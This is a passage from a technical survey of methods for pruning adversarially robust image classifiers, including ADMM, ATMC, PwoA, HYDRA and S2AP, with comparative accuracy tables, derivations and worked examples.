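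The next table gives their results for LeNet, a small digit-recognition network, as clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under PGD. The "dense" row shows networks adversarially trained at full width, and the rows below it show the same networks after pruning.

| | Starting width 1 | Starting width 2 | Starting width 4 | Starting width 8 | Starting width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 11.35 / 11.35 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 98.15 / 91.38 | 98.85 / 93.51 | 99.02 / 94.65 |
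| Pruned to 1 | – | 11.35 / 11.35 | 96.22 / 89.41 | 97.31 / 92.16 | 96.19 / 87.79 |
| Pruned to 2 | – | – | 97.68 / 91.77 | 98.31 / 93.93 | 98.07 / 89.95 |
| Pruned to 4 | – | – | – | 98.87 / 94.27 | 98.87 / 94.77 |
| Pruned to 8 | – | – | – | – | 99.01 / 95.44 |

Direct adversarial training fails at widths 1 and 2, but pruning can produce robust networks at both widths from any larger network that trained successfully. Pruning can't repair a failed network, so pruning the failed width-2 network to width 1 also fails. Starting from a larger network isn't always better. The best width-1 network was pruned from width 8, and starting from width 16 instead lowered robust accuracy by more than four points.

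Ye and colleagues concluded that training such a small network from scratch is extremely difficult. They tried seven ways of setting the initial weights with three optimisers, ten runs each, and 19 of the 21 combinations stayed at 11.35 per cent accuracy. The two exceptions weaken the conclusion more than they acknowledge. With the optimiser Adam and one common initialisation, one run in ten succeeded, and the ten runs averaged 19.68 per cent clean accuracy and 19.02 per cent robust accuracy. If the other nine stayed at 11.35, the successful run must have reached about 95 and 88 per cent, close to the network pruned from width 4. With Adam and uniform initial weights, the averages were 78.86 and 70.47 per cent, so most of the runs must have succeeded. On MNIST, pruning produced a small robust network much more dependably than training from scratch, although training from scratch sometimes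 worked.

### Results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10 the benefit is smaller. The networks here are versions of ResNet-18, with width 16 as the full size.

| | Starting width 1 | Starting width 2 | Starting width 4 | Starting width 8 | Starting width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 57.16 / 34.40 | 71.16 / 42.45 | 77.35 / 44.99 | 77.26 / 47.28 | 82.71 / 49.31 |
| Pruned to 1 | – | 64.53 / 37.90 | 64.36 / 37.78 | 64.52 / 38.01 | 64.17 / 37.99 |
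| Pruned to 2 | – | – | 73.21 / 43.14 | 73.36 / 43.17 | 71.80 / 42.86 |
| Pruned to 4 | – | – | – | 78.12 / 45.49 | 78.85 / 47.19 |
| Pruned to 8 | – | – | – | – | 81.83 / 48.00 |

Pruning a network to width 1 gives about 3.5 points more robust accuracy and 7 points more clean accuracy than training directly at that width, and the starting width makes almost no difference. At width 2, the gain in robust accuracy is less than one point. The full network keeps 97 per cent of its robust accuracy when pruned to half its width, and 77 per cent when pruned to a sixteenth, where fewer than one weight in 200 remains. These figures are all slightly optimistic because Ye and colleagues used the loss on the test images to choose which version of each network to report.

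Magnitude pruning followed by adversarial retraining is a more informative baseline than training from scratch, which is easy for a pruning method to beat. Ye and colleagues tried it on the same ResNets and reported the results in an appendix. Going from width 16 to width 1, it reached 60.26 per cent clean and 36.18 per cent robust accuracy, against 64.17 and 37.99 for ADMM, which was ADMM's largest gain in robust accuracy. From width 2 to 1 or from 4 to 2, the two methods were practically tied. ADMM helps most when pruning is heavy. At moderate levels, retraining makes up for the simpler way of choosing which weights to remove, as it did in the earlier experiments with magnitude pruning.

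### The final cut is still by magnitude

Sehwag and colleagues objected that ADMM pruning still relies on the old heuristic of keeping the weights with the largest magnitudes. The robust loss influences the values of the weights, but magnitude alone determines which ones are kept, both in each projection and in the final pruning step.

The objection is fair but incomplete, because it leaves out the dual variable. In the earlier linear example, suppose only one of the two weights can stay, the harmful weight of 8 or the useful weight of 0.5. The first projection keeps the 8. If neither weight moved, the entry for the useful weight in θ + u would grow by 0.5 each round and pass 8 in the seventeenth round. In a real run, the robust loss would also shrink the harmful weight, so the switch would come sooner. ADMM can find the right answer, but a small weight starts at a disadvantage unrelated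 to robustness.

To measure how much this reduces accuracy, Sehwag and colleagues compared ADMM with HYDRA, which scores each weight by its effect on the robust loss. Both methods pruned the same adversarially trained VGG-16, which had 79.4 per cent clean and 44.2 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and both used the same form of adversarial training. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD.

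| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 76.3 / 44.4 | 72.9 / 43.6 | 55.2 / 34.1 |
| HYDRA | 76.6 / 45.1 | 74.0 / 44.7 | 59.9 / 37.9 |

At 90 per cent sparsity, neither method loses any robust accuracy. At 99 per cent, HYDRA is ahead by 3.8 points of robust accuracy and 4.7 points of clean accuracy. It also needed only 20 passes through the data to choose its mask, against 100 for ADMM. (Magnitude pruning also scored 34.1 per cent in the earlier experiments, but from a much more robust dense network, so it lost far more.)

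HYDRA also outperformed ADMM on six other architectures at 99 per cent sparsity. On five of them, its robust accuracy was 2.9 to 6.3 points higher. On the sixth, MobileNet-v2, which was already designed to be compact, ADMM failed to converge and ended at 10 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing, while HYDRA reached 39.7 per cent clean and 26.4 per cent robust accuracy. ADMM is sensitive to ρ, so a different setting might have avoided this failure, but having to tune ρ for each network would make the method less useful.

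These comparisons come from HYDRA's own developers, and an independent one is more favourable to ADMM. Piras and colleagues pruned networks to 99 per cent sparsity with both methods and measured their robust accuracy with AutoAttack. On VGG-16, HYDRA scored 35.6 per cent and ADMM 31.3. On ResNet-18, the gap was smaller, at 38.8 to 37.2, and the ADMM network had started from a less robust dense network, so the two methods retained about the same share of the original robustness, 83 and 84 per cent. Plain magnitude pruning scored 27.5 per cent on VGG-16 and 30.0 on ResNet-18. Solving the constrained problem therefore adds several points over magnitude pruning alone, even though ADMM also removes weights by size in its final step, and how much more HYDRA adds depends on the network.

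### ATMC: cutting after every training step

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, enforced the sparsity limit more directly. Their framework, ATMC, minimises the robust loss subject to a single limit k on the number of non-zero weights in the whole network. Its pruning part needs no second copy of the weights. After each gradient step on a perturbed batch, it keeps the k largest weights and sets all others to zero:

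$$\theta \leftarrow \Pi_{\|\theta\|_0 \le k}\left(\theta - \gamma\,\nabla_{\theta} L(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}, y)\right)$$

Here γ is the step size and x^adv is the perturbed image. A removed weight starts each step from zero and returns only if one gradient step makes it larger than the smallest weight in the kept set. Weights can return more easily under ADMM, because a weight outside the kept set retains its value and adds to its entry in u each round.

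The full ATMC also stores each layer as a product of two sparse matrices plus a sparse correction, and can restrict the weights to a few distinct values. ATMC uses ADMM only for that last restriction. The experiments include the pruning part alone as a baseline, so readers can see what each component adds. The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Method | 99.5% sparsity | 99.7% sparsity | 99.9% sparsity |
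|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning, then adversarial fine-tuning | 45.7 | 42.5 | 34.0 |
| Cutting after every training step | 48.1 | 45.6 | 35.3 |
| ATMC with factorised layers | 48.8 | 46.5 | 36.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from pruning and training together, and the factorised layers add less than one point. The advantage can be larger at extreme sparsity. On a ResNet-101 with only 0.08 per cent of its weights left and a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255, magnitude pruning scored 32.5 per cent, pruning after every step scored 40.2 per cent, and ATMC scored 43.5 per cent.

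Gui and colleagues reported 36 per cent robust accuracy for a network that kept one weight in a thousand, but they tested it with a weak attack, the same seven-step PGD that they used in training. AutoAttack would probably give lower figures. The differences between the methods are more trustworthy than the absolute accuracies, because the paper's tests used the same attack for every method.

### PwoA: pruning without new attacks

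All of these methods run PGD on every batch, which takes most of the training time. Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* whether that is necessary when a robust dense network already exists. Their method, PwoA, keeps the three steps of ADMM but replaces the robust loss with one that uses only clean images.

The main part of the new loss is distillation, which trains one network to imitate the outputs of another. The dense robust network T serves as the teacher and doesn't change. The network h being pruned starts as a copy of it and learns to give the same class probabilities:

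$$L_D(\theta) = \tau^2\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(h_{\theta}^{\tau}(x),\, T^{\tau}(x)\right)\right]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The network divides its class scores by the temperature τ before turning them into probabilities. Jian and colleagues set τ to 30, which makes the probabilities nearly equal, so the pruned network has to match the teacher's scores for all the classes, not just the teacher's top choice.

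A smaller second part uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. For a batch of n images, it compares a matrix K of similarities between the images with a matrix K′ of similarities between the outputs they produce in some layer:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\operatorname{tr}\left(K H K' H\right)$$

The matrix H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when similar images also produce similar outputs. PwoA penalises dependence between each layer's output and the input image, and rewards dependence between that output and the correct label. The idea is that a layer carrying less detail about the image will also pass on less of an attacker's perturbation.

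Jian and colleagues tested combinations of these terms on a WideResNet-34-10 that another group had trained. Before pruning, the network had 88.2 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 52.6 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The table gives AutoAttack results after pruning.

| Loss, on clean images only | 75% sparsity | 87.5% sparsity | 93.75% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
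| Distillation | 48.3 | 44.9 | 42.0 |
| Distillation and HSIC | 49.0 | 46.1 | 43.3 |

Training on the correct labels raised clean accuracy to 93.6 per cent at 75 per cent sparsity but eliminated robustness. Distillation preserved most of the robustness, and HSIC added about one point. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, adding the ordinary label loss to PwoA with even a weight of 0.1 lowered robust accuracy from 26.4 to 22.5 per cent, and a weight of 1 lowered it to 0.1 per cent. The pruned network seems to get its robustness from the teacher's scores, since nothing else in the clean data provides much.

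PwoA does save training time. Without perturbed images, the accuracy of both ADMM and HYDRA under AutoAttack fell to zero. To match PwoA at 75 per cent sparsity on CIFAR-10, they needed enough perturbed images to make training four to seven times longer, and on CIFAR-100 they never matched it. HYDRA was at some disadvantage because its training loss differed from the one used to train the dense network.

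PwoA can also use perturbed images. With a fifth of the training images perturbed, it scored 51.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 75 per cent sparsity, against 48.1 for HYDRA and 43.3 for ADMM. At 93.75 per cent sparsity, its lead over HYDRA shrank from 3.0 points to 0.7, because PwoA lost 2.6 points and HYDRA lost almost none. In Piras and colleagues' tests at 99 per cent sparsity, PwoA fell well behind. Imitating a robust teacher on clean images works while the pruned network has enough weights to copy the teacher closely. With fewer weights, the copy is less exact, and no term in the loss makes the remaining errors harmless under attack.

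## Learning the mask from importance scores

ADMM adjusts the weights until their sizes show which ones to remove. HYDRA instead holds the weights fixed while it learns an importance score for each one by gradient descent on the robust loss. It then prunes all but the highest-scoring weights.

The technique comes from edge-popup, an algorithm that Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues introduced in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). They wanted to show that a large network with random, untrained weights already contains a good classifier, which can be found just by choosing which weights to keep. On ImageNet, keeping 30 per cent of the weights of a random Wide ResNet-50 gave 73.3 per cent accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34. Sehwag and colleagues ran the same kind of search on an adversarially trained network, replaced the ordinary loss with the robust loss,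 changed the starting scores and added fine-tuning.

### The search, step by step

1. Train the dense network adversarially, then freeze its weights θ.
2. Give every weight a score s, at first proportional to the weight itself.
3. For each batch of images, build a mask that keeps the weights with the largest absolute scores, the same fraction in every layer.
4. Run PGD against the masked network.
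5. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and update the scores of all the weights, including those that the mask leaves out.
6. After the last batch, fix the mask and fine-tune the kept weights adversarially, starting from their pretrained values.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to solving this problem, where R is the robust loss and M(s, k) is the mask that keeps the k top-scoring weights:

$$\min_{s}\; R\left(\theta \odot M(s,k)\right)$$

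Piras and colleagues point out that other score-based methods, including HARP, fit the same formula with a different loss. The scores can take any value, so the search no longer has to step between zeros and ones. But a tiny change in a score almost never alters the ranking, and therefore the mask, so the gradient of M is zero nearly everywhere and HYDRA cannot use it to update the scores.

### What a score's gradient measures

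The straight-through estimator gets round this. On the forward pass the network uses the real mask of zeros and ones. On the backward pass, the gradient goes through the masking step as if the mask entry were equal to the score. Write θ̃ᵢ = θᵢmᵢ for the value that the network actually uses, which is θᵢ for a kept weight and 0 for a removed one. The chain rule gives:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \tilde\theta_i}\cdot\theta_i\cdot\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial s_i}$$

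The estimator sets the last factor to 1, which leaves the loss gradient times the weight:

$$g_i = \theta_i\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial \tilde\theta_i}$$

Because the ranking uses absolute scores, the sign of the score also enters the derivative. The result is a simple rule for the size of the score, with η as the step size:

$$|s_i| \leftarrow |s_i| - \eta\, g_i$$

The quantity gᵢ has a direct interpretation. Removing a kept weight changes its value from θᵢ to 0, and a first-order Taylor expansion predicts this change in the loss:

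$$R(\tilde\theta_i = 0) - R(\tilde\theta_i = \theta_i) \approx -\theta_i\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial \tilde\theta_i} = -g_i$$

Each update raises the score of a kept weight in proportion to the estimated increase in loss from removing it. Restoring a removed weight changes the loss by about +gᵢ, so if gᵢ is negative, restoring the weight would lower the loss and its score rises. Backpropagation can compute this gradient even while the weight is set to zero, because the gradient depends on the input to the connection and on how the connection's output affects the loss. A removed weight's score can therefore rise enough for the weight to be restored, even if it has never been active.

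Ramanujan and colleagues proved that when a score update replaces one weight in the mask with another that feeds the same unit, the loss on the current batch falls, provided the loss is smooth enough for second-order terms not to matter. Suppose weight i replaces weight j. Before the update j had the higher score and afterwards i did, so i's score must have risen relative to j's. This means that gᵢ − gⱼ, the first-order change in the loss from the swap, is negative. They also extended the proof to several swaps at once within a single layer.

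This proviso matters because a swap sets one weight to zero and restores another to its full value. With a robust loss, the estimate for a pruned weight also comes from an attack that ignored that weight, because PGD computed its perturbations using only the weights in use. Once the weight is restored, the next attack can exploit it, and the weight's score may fall again.

Repeating the estimate many times partly corrects this, because HYDRA recomputes the gradients after each change of mask. Once it has removed one of two weights that can replace each other, the estimated importance of the other goes up.

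### A swap between two weights

This example uses the four weights from the ADMM example, 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and two of them can be kept. Dividing each by the largest gives starting scores with absolute values of 1.00, 0.44, 0.33 and 0.11, so the first mask keeps weights 1 and 2. The second row of the table gives hypothetical loss gradients from backpropagation after a PGD attack on this masked network. The step size is 0.5, larger than a real search would use, so that one update shows a swap.

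| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight θ | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Loss gradient | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| g, gradient times weight | −0.18 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Score before | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Score after | 1.09 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| In the mask before | yes | yes | no | no |
| In the mask after | yes | no | yes | no |

Weight 2 has a positive g, so removing it should lower the robust loss by about 0.20. Restoring weight 3 should lower it by another 0.30. The update lowers weight 2's score and raises weight 3's, without changing the values of any of the four weights. The two scores swap ranks, so the mask now keeps weight 3 instead of weight 2, for a total predicted reduction in robust loss of 0.50.

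A weight's size still has some influence, because g contains θ as a factor. If a weight is very close to zero, so is its g, and its score hardly changes. The weight therefore stays out of the mask, as in the histograms from the HYDRA paper. This is reasonable because removing such a weight barely changes the network. Among larger weights, the gradient can outweigh the size.

### Where the scores start

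Edge-popup started from random scores. It did best when it kept between 30 and 70 per cent of the weights, where the number of possible masks is greatest, and did badly when it kept very few. HYDRA has to work with 1 per cent. Sehwag and colleagues found that the search then depends heavily on the starting scores, and proposed a scaled initialisation that divides the weights of each layer by the largest absolute value in that layer:

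$$s^{(0)} \propto \frac{\theta}{\max|\theta|}$$

Because the search begins at the magnitude mask, a comparison between the two methods measures what the search adds.

They tested the choice on the VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 at 99 per cent sparsity, with these robust accuracies after fine-tuning:

| How the mask was chosen | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning, no search | 34.1 |
| Search from random scores, several distributions | 36.4–36.8 |
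| Search from scaled scores | 41.7 |

The search beats magnitude pruning by 2.3 to 2.7 points even when it starts from random scores. Starting from scaled scores based on weight magnitude, which the search then corrects, adds about five more points, or roughly two-thirds of HYDRA's total gain.

One conference reviewer of the paper by Sehwag and colleagues called the method a straightforward combination of edge-popup with a robust loss. Two others attributed its gains to the initialisation and complained that the paper didn't explain why the initialisation helps. A plausible explanation is that a random 1 per cent of a trained network classifies no better than chance. The gradients of such a network have little to do with which weights would matter in a working one, and 20 passes through the data may be too few to recover from that start. The magnitude mask also damages the network, but the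 larger weights it keeps still hold part of what the network learned, so the first estimates of importance are more useful.

### Time and data

Each of the 20 passes in the CIFAR-10 search runs PGD on every batch, so it takes about as much compute as a pass of adversarial training. Piras and colleagues gave pretraining and fine-tuning 100 passes each, so the search increased the total by a tenth. On ImageNet, Sehwag and colleagues ran the search for 90 passes, which is a much larger addition.

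Most of the gain from the mask search came in the first few passes over the data, with diminishing returns up to a hundred. Very small samples hardly helped, and the benefit began at about 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 5,000 images. This is to be expected, since the method averages noisy estimates for millions of weights. Magnitude pruning needs no data to choose its mask, so it remains the natural choice for someone who has a trained network and few images.

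### Accuracy after pruning

HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning grows with sparsity, as the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison showed. On ImageNet at 99 per cent sparsity, HYDRA reached 13.0 per cent robust accuracy and magnitude pruning 9.8, against 32.0 for the dense ResNet-50. HYDRA's result is a third higher than magnitude pruning's, but it is only 41 per cent of the dense network's because a better mask can't make up for the lack of capacity on a dataset this hard.

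Piras and colleagues later reran HYDRA with TRADES as the robust loss and AutoAttack as the test, at a budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Network and dataset | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 47.6 ± 0.8 | 46.8 ± 1.3 | 43.0 ± 1.4 | 36.1 ± 1.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 44.6 ± 0.1 | 43.1 ± 0.2 | 40.8 ± 0.7 | 33.2 ± 1.4 |
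| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 50.2 ± 0.7 | 50.2 ± 0.4 | 49.2 ± 0.2 | 42.3 ± 0.6 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 42.6 ± 1.0 | 41.8 ± 0.7 | 40.5 ± 0.2 | 40.8 ± 0.8 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 46.1 ± 1.2 | 48.0 ± 0.8 | 46.0 ± 0.8 | 41.5 ± 0.7 |
| WideResNet-28-4, SVHN | 43.0 ± 0.8 | 36.3 ± 0.4 | 44.0 ± 0.7 | 31.2 ± 0.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 29.7 ± 0.5 | 20.1 ± 0.3 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 11.4 ± 0.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet loses one point of accuracy between 80 and 95 per cent sparsity and another seven by 99 per cent. On ImageNet, accuracy falls much earlier, by nearly ten points between 80 and 90 per cent.

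On SVHN, the WideResNet's robust accuracy drops, recovers and drops again as sparsity rises, while its clean accuracy goes from 93.4 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity to 89.6 at 95 and 93.1 at 99. Repeated runs agreed to within a point, so luck in a single run doesn't explain this odd pattern. The networks seem to have settled at different trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy, so a comparison of masks on this network would be hard to interpret.

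Training details also affect the results on CIFAR-10. In the earlier survey's AutoAttack tests at 99 per cent sparsity, HYDRA scored two to three points higher on both VGG-16 and ResNet-18. A gap of that size between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better when the results come from different papers.

Pruning can preserve a network's clean accuracy without preserving its robustness. The ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 80.7 per cent at 80 per cent sparsity and 80.5 per cent at 99 per cent sparsity, but its robust accuracy fell by more than 11 points. This is a counterexample to the suspicion of one reviewer of the paper by Sehwag and colleagues that robustness follows clean accuracy, so that any pruning method good at preserving one would preserve the other.

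The same reviewer's other request, to separate the effect of the search from that of the robust loss, was harder to dismiss. HYDRA differs from magnitude pruning in both. It also beat magnitude pruning on the normally trained VGG-16, where no attack was used, so part of its advantage comes simply from learning the mask. The cleanest test would be to learn one mask from clean images and another from perturbed ones, then fine-tune both networks adversarially.

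Piras and colleagues also tried HYDRA on a small vision transformer, pruning every linear layer except the last. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 26.5 per cent at 20 per cent sparsity and 24.7 per cent at 50 per cent sparsity. The importance scores work on this architecture without modification, but these sparsities are too low to test the method rigorously.

### What the mask does before fine-tuning

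Fine-tuning can hide a bad mask, as the early magnitude-pruning experiments showed, so measuring the network's performance before fine-tuning is useful. Piras and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, again with AutoAttack.

| Network | 90% sparsity, before | 90% sparsity, after | 99% sparsity, before | 99% sparsity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 47.4 | 46.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| VGG-16 | 38.1 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 33.2 |
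| WideResNet-28-4 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 34.6 | 42.3 |

At 90 per cent sparsity, a VGG-16 with a learned mask and unchanged pretrained weights has 38.1 per cent robust accuracy. The VGG-16 that Sehwag and colleagues pruned by magnitude in 2019 scored 10 per cent at the same sparsity, even though the attack was weaker. The two networks were trained differently, but the 28-point gap is far too large for that alone to explain. On ResNet-18, fine-tuning adds almost nothing.

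How much a network recovers in fine-tuning depends on more than its robust loss at the end of the search. At 99 per cent sparsity, ResNet-18 and the WideResNet are within a point of each other before fine-tuning, but the WideResNet leads by six points afterwards. HYDRA optimises only the starting point for fine-tuning. The search can also be unsteady, because a small change in scores near the cut-off may replace many weights at once.

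Choosing a mask can produce robustness that the original network lacked. Sehwag and colleagues searched a normally trained network and found a subnetwork with half the weights and 43.5 per cent robust accuracy. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) reported robust subnetworks in randomly initialised networks whose weights were never trained.

### Certified objectives

The score update works with any loss that has a gradient, not just one based on PGD, so Sehwag and colleagues also used it to prune networks for certified robustness. A certificate guarantees that no perturbation within the budget, whatever attack produces it, changes the network's prediction on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with such a guarantee.

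PGD can't provide one. It finds some perturbation inside the budget, so the loss it reports may be lower than the true worst case. Certified training usually works from the other side, with an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The simplest bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which follows a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. If the inputs to a layer with weight matrix W and bias b have midpoints μ and may vary by r in either direction, its outputs have these midpoints and ranges:

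$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

At the last layer, each class score has an upper bound ō and a lower bound o̲. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, give the resulting loss, which is the usual cross-entropy with the correct class y at its lowest possible score and every other class at its highest:

$$L_{\text{IBP}} = \ln\left(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{\,\bar{o}_i - \underline{o}_y}\right)$$

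HYDRA can put such a loss in place of R in all three stages and keep the scores, the ranking and the initialisation as they are. Sehwag and colleagues tried three certified objectives:

- CROWN-IBP combines interval bounds with tighter linear bounds on the network's output.
- MixTrain computes bounds for a random part of the training data and mixes the resulting loss with the ordinary one, which saves time.
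- Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the image many times and takes the most common answer. Its guarantee is statistical, and measures perturbations by Euclidean distance.

They reported gains over magnitude pruning here too, but some runs failed to converge. These ended at 10.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 or 19.6 per cent on SVHN, which is what a network scores if it gives the same answer to every image. The digit 1 makes up 19.6 per cent of the SVHN test set. When only one method fails to converge, the difference in accuracy is large, but it reflects how easily each network trains at that sparsity and is poor evidence about which weights are worth keeping.

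In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) independently repeated the CROWN-IBP experiment on SVHN with the released HYDRA code and got a result unfavourable to HYDRA. The dense network had a certified accuracy of 49.0 per cent.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 49.5 | 45.6 | 47.5 |
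| HYDRA | 48.6 | 44.2 | 44.1 |

Magnitude pruning scored higher at every sparsity. It also scored two points more at 99 per cent than at 95, which suggests a fair amount of noise, so only the 3.3-point gap at the highest sparsity looks meaningful. Still, these results show no sign of the large advantage that HYDRA has under PGD training.

The main experiments of Li and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network with certified bounds, pruned it in 16 rounds, and reset the remaining weights to their initial values after each round. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, the dense network had 43.0 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 50.1 per cent for the best network from magnitude pruning and 48.3 per cent for the best from HYDRA. At 8/255 the two methods were nearly equal, at 29.8 and 29.5 per cent. These figures are averages over five runs, but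 they cover only 200 test images, and the same images were used to choose the best sparsity. The procedure also differed from HYDRA's own, which prunes once and fine-tunes from the pretrained weights.

Both methods beat the dense network at the smaller budget, which rarely happens with PGD training. Pruning can help here because, in the formula for r′, every weight adds its absolute value times r to the range, whether or not the inputs could all reach their worst values together. If the four weights from the earlier example feed one unit and each input can vary by 0.1 either way, the output can vary by 0.17, or by 0.12 with only weights 1 and 3 left. Pruning therefore tightens the bound directly, and a network may gain certified accuracy because its robustness has become easier to prove.

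The same formula may explain why magnitude pruning does so well here. Interval bounds penalise the absolute size of weights in every layer, much as an attack does in a linear classifier. Certified training should then shrink weights that widen the bounds without helping the classification, which would make size a better guide to which weights to keep. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they did try HYDRA on networks trained with FGSM, which has no such penalty. On SVHN at 97 per cent sparsity, HYDRA reached 41.5 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 31.0 per cent for magnitude pruning. On CIFAR-10, the two methods tied at 23.5 per cent.

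Xu and Singh's certified pruning method, CACTUS, trains the weights to work with a set of simple masks, whereas HYDRA fits a mask to fixed weights. One mask might keep the full network and another might remove the smallest 70 per cent of its weights. Each training step recomputes the masks from the current weights, adds up an ordinary and a certified loss for every masked version, and updates the weights they share. The trained network can run at several sparsities without retraining, which suits a device whose free memory varies. HYDRA would need a new search and more fine-tuning for each sparsity. Xu and Singh choose the masks by weight magnitude and report better clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods in most of their tests.

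## Making the mask search less sensitive to small score changes

In HYDRA's mask search, a tiny update to scores near the cut-off can swap weights in and out of the mask and make the robust loss jump. Researchers call a loss "sharp" when small changes can raise it a lot. S2AP (score-space sharpness-aware adversarial pruning) steers the search towards scores where small changes raise the loss only slightly. Piras and colleagues designed it as an add-on for any method that learns importance scores, and tested it mainly on HYDRA and on HARP, which also learns how much to remove from each layer.

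### One uphill step before each update

The technique comes from Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, who applied it to the weights of dense networks during adversarial training. S2AP applies it to the scores. With R as the robust loss and M(s, k) as the mask that keeps the k top-scoring weights, the problem is:

$$\min_{s}\;\max_{\nu}\; R\left(\theta \odot M(s+\nu,\,k)\right)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \|\nu_l\| \le \gamma\,\|s_l\| \;\text{ for every layer } l$$

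Here ν is a change to the scores, and γ limits its size in each layer to a small fraction of the size of that layer's scores. Piras and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.00075 to 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the best value was 0.001 for ResNet-18 and the WideResNet, and 0.0025 for VGG-16.

The first five of the 20 passes through the data are an ordinary search. After that, each batch goes through these steps:

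1. Run PGD against the masked network.
2. Compute the gradient of the robust loss with respect to the scores, and take one step uphill to get ν.
3. In any layer where ν is larger than γ allows, scale it back to the limit.
4. Build a new mask from s + ν, compute the gradient there, and use it to update the scores.
5. Subtract ν again.

The last two steps amount to this, with η as the step size:

$$s \leftarrow (s+\nu) - \eta\,\nabla R\left(\theta \odot M(s+\nu,\,k)\right) - \nu$$

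Piras and colleagues' published pseudocode for fine-tuning, which follows the same pattern, subtracts the perturbation from weights it was never added to. The version above follows Wu and colleagues and is almost certainly what Piras and colleagues meant.

If ν moves no score across the cut-off, the mask stays the same and the update is identical to HYDRA's. S2AP therefore differs from HYDRA only through weights near the cut-off. Suppose a layer has four weights with scores of 1.00, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.10, and pruning keeps two. The table shows one update for the two middle weights, with hypothetical gradients, γ = 0.01 and η = 0.1. As before, g is the loss gradient times the weight, and a negative g raises the score.

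| | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.410 | 0.400 |
| g with weight 2 in the mask | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Perturbed score | 0.400 | 0.405 |
| g with weight 3 in the mask instead | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| New score, HYDRA | 0.412 | 0.399 |
| New score, S2AP | 0.440 | 0.380 |

HYDRA's gradient is small because the network works well with its current mask, and a first-order estimate misses the effect of a full swap. S2AP computes the gradient after the swap, when removing weight 2 has made the network perform worse. This widens the gap between the scores from 0.01 to 0.06, so the next noisy batch is less likely to reverse their order. If the two weights were interchangeable, the gradient after the swap would stay small and the scores would stay close, but swapping them would do no harm.

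The extra step takes little time, because PGD already needs about ten gradient computations per batch. In Piras and colleagues' timings, S2AP lengthened the search by 6 to 23 per cent. On ImageNet it went from 15.1 to 17.1 hours on one graphics processor. (Most of their printed percentages are slightly too low, because they divide the extra time by the longer total.)

### Whether the search becomes flatter and steadier

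Piras and colleagues measured sharpness in two ways. The first is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives of the robust loss with respect to the scores. It gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. They estimated it by power iteration: start from a random vector v, multiply it by H ten times, rescaling it to length one each time, and then compute

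$$\lambda_{\max} \approx v^{\top} H v$$

This eigenvalue was lower with S2AP, with a few exceptions. Its meaning is less clear, because the loss changes only when two scores swap ranks, so the loss's true second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The eigenvalue must describe the smooth substitute that the straight-through estimator provides, which leaves out the jumps that S2AP is meant to reduce.

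The second measure does include the jumps. It uses a gradient attack on the finished scores to find the small change that raises the loss most, and records the rise. For HARP on ResNet-18 at 80 per cent sparsity, S2AP reduced the rise from 0.221 to 0.203 at the largest change tested. But for HARP on VGG-16 at 90 per cent and on the WideResNet at 99 per cent, S2AP made the loss slightly sharper at every size of change. Robust accuracy still went up a little in both cases, so a flatter loss can't fully explain S2AP's gains.

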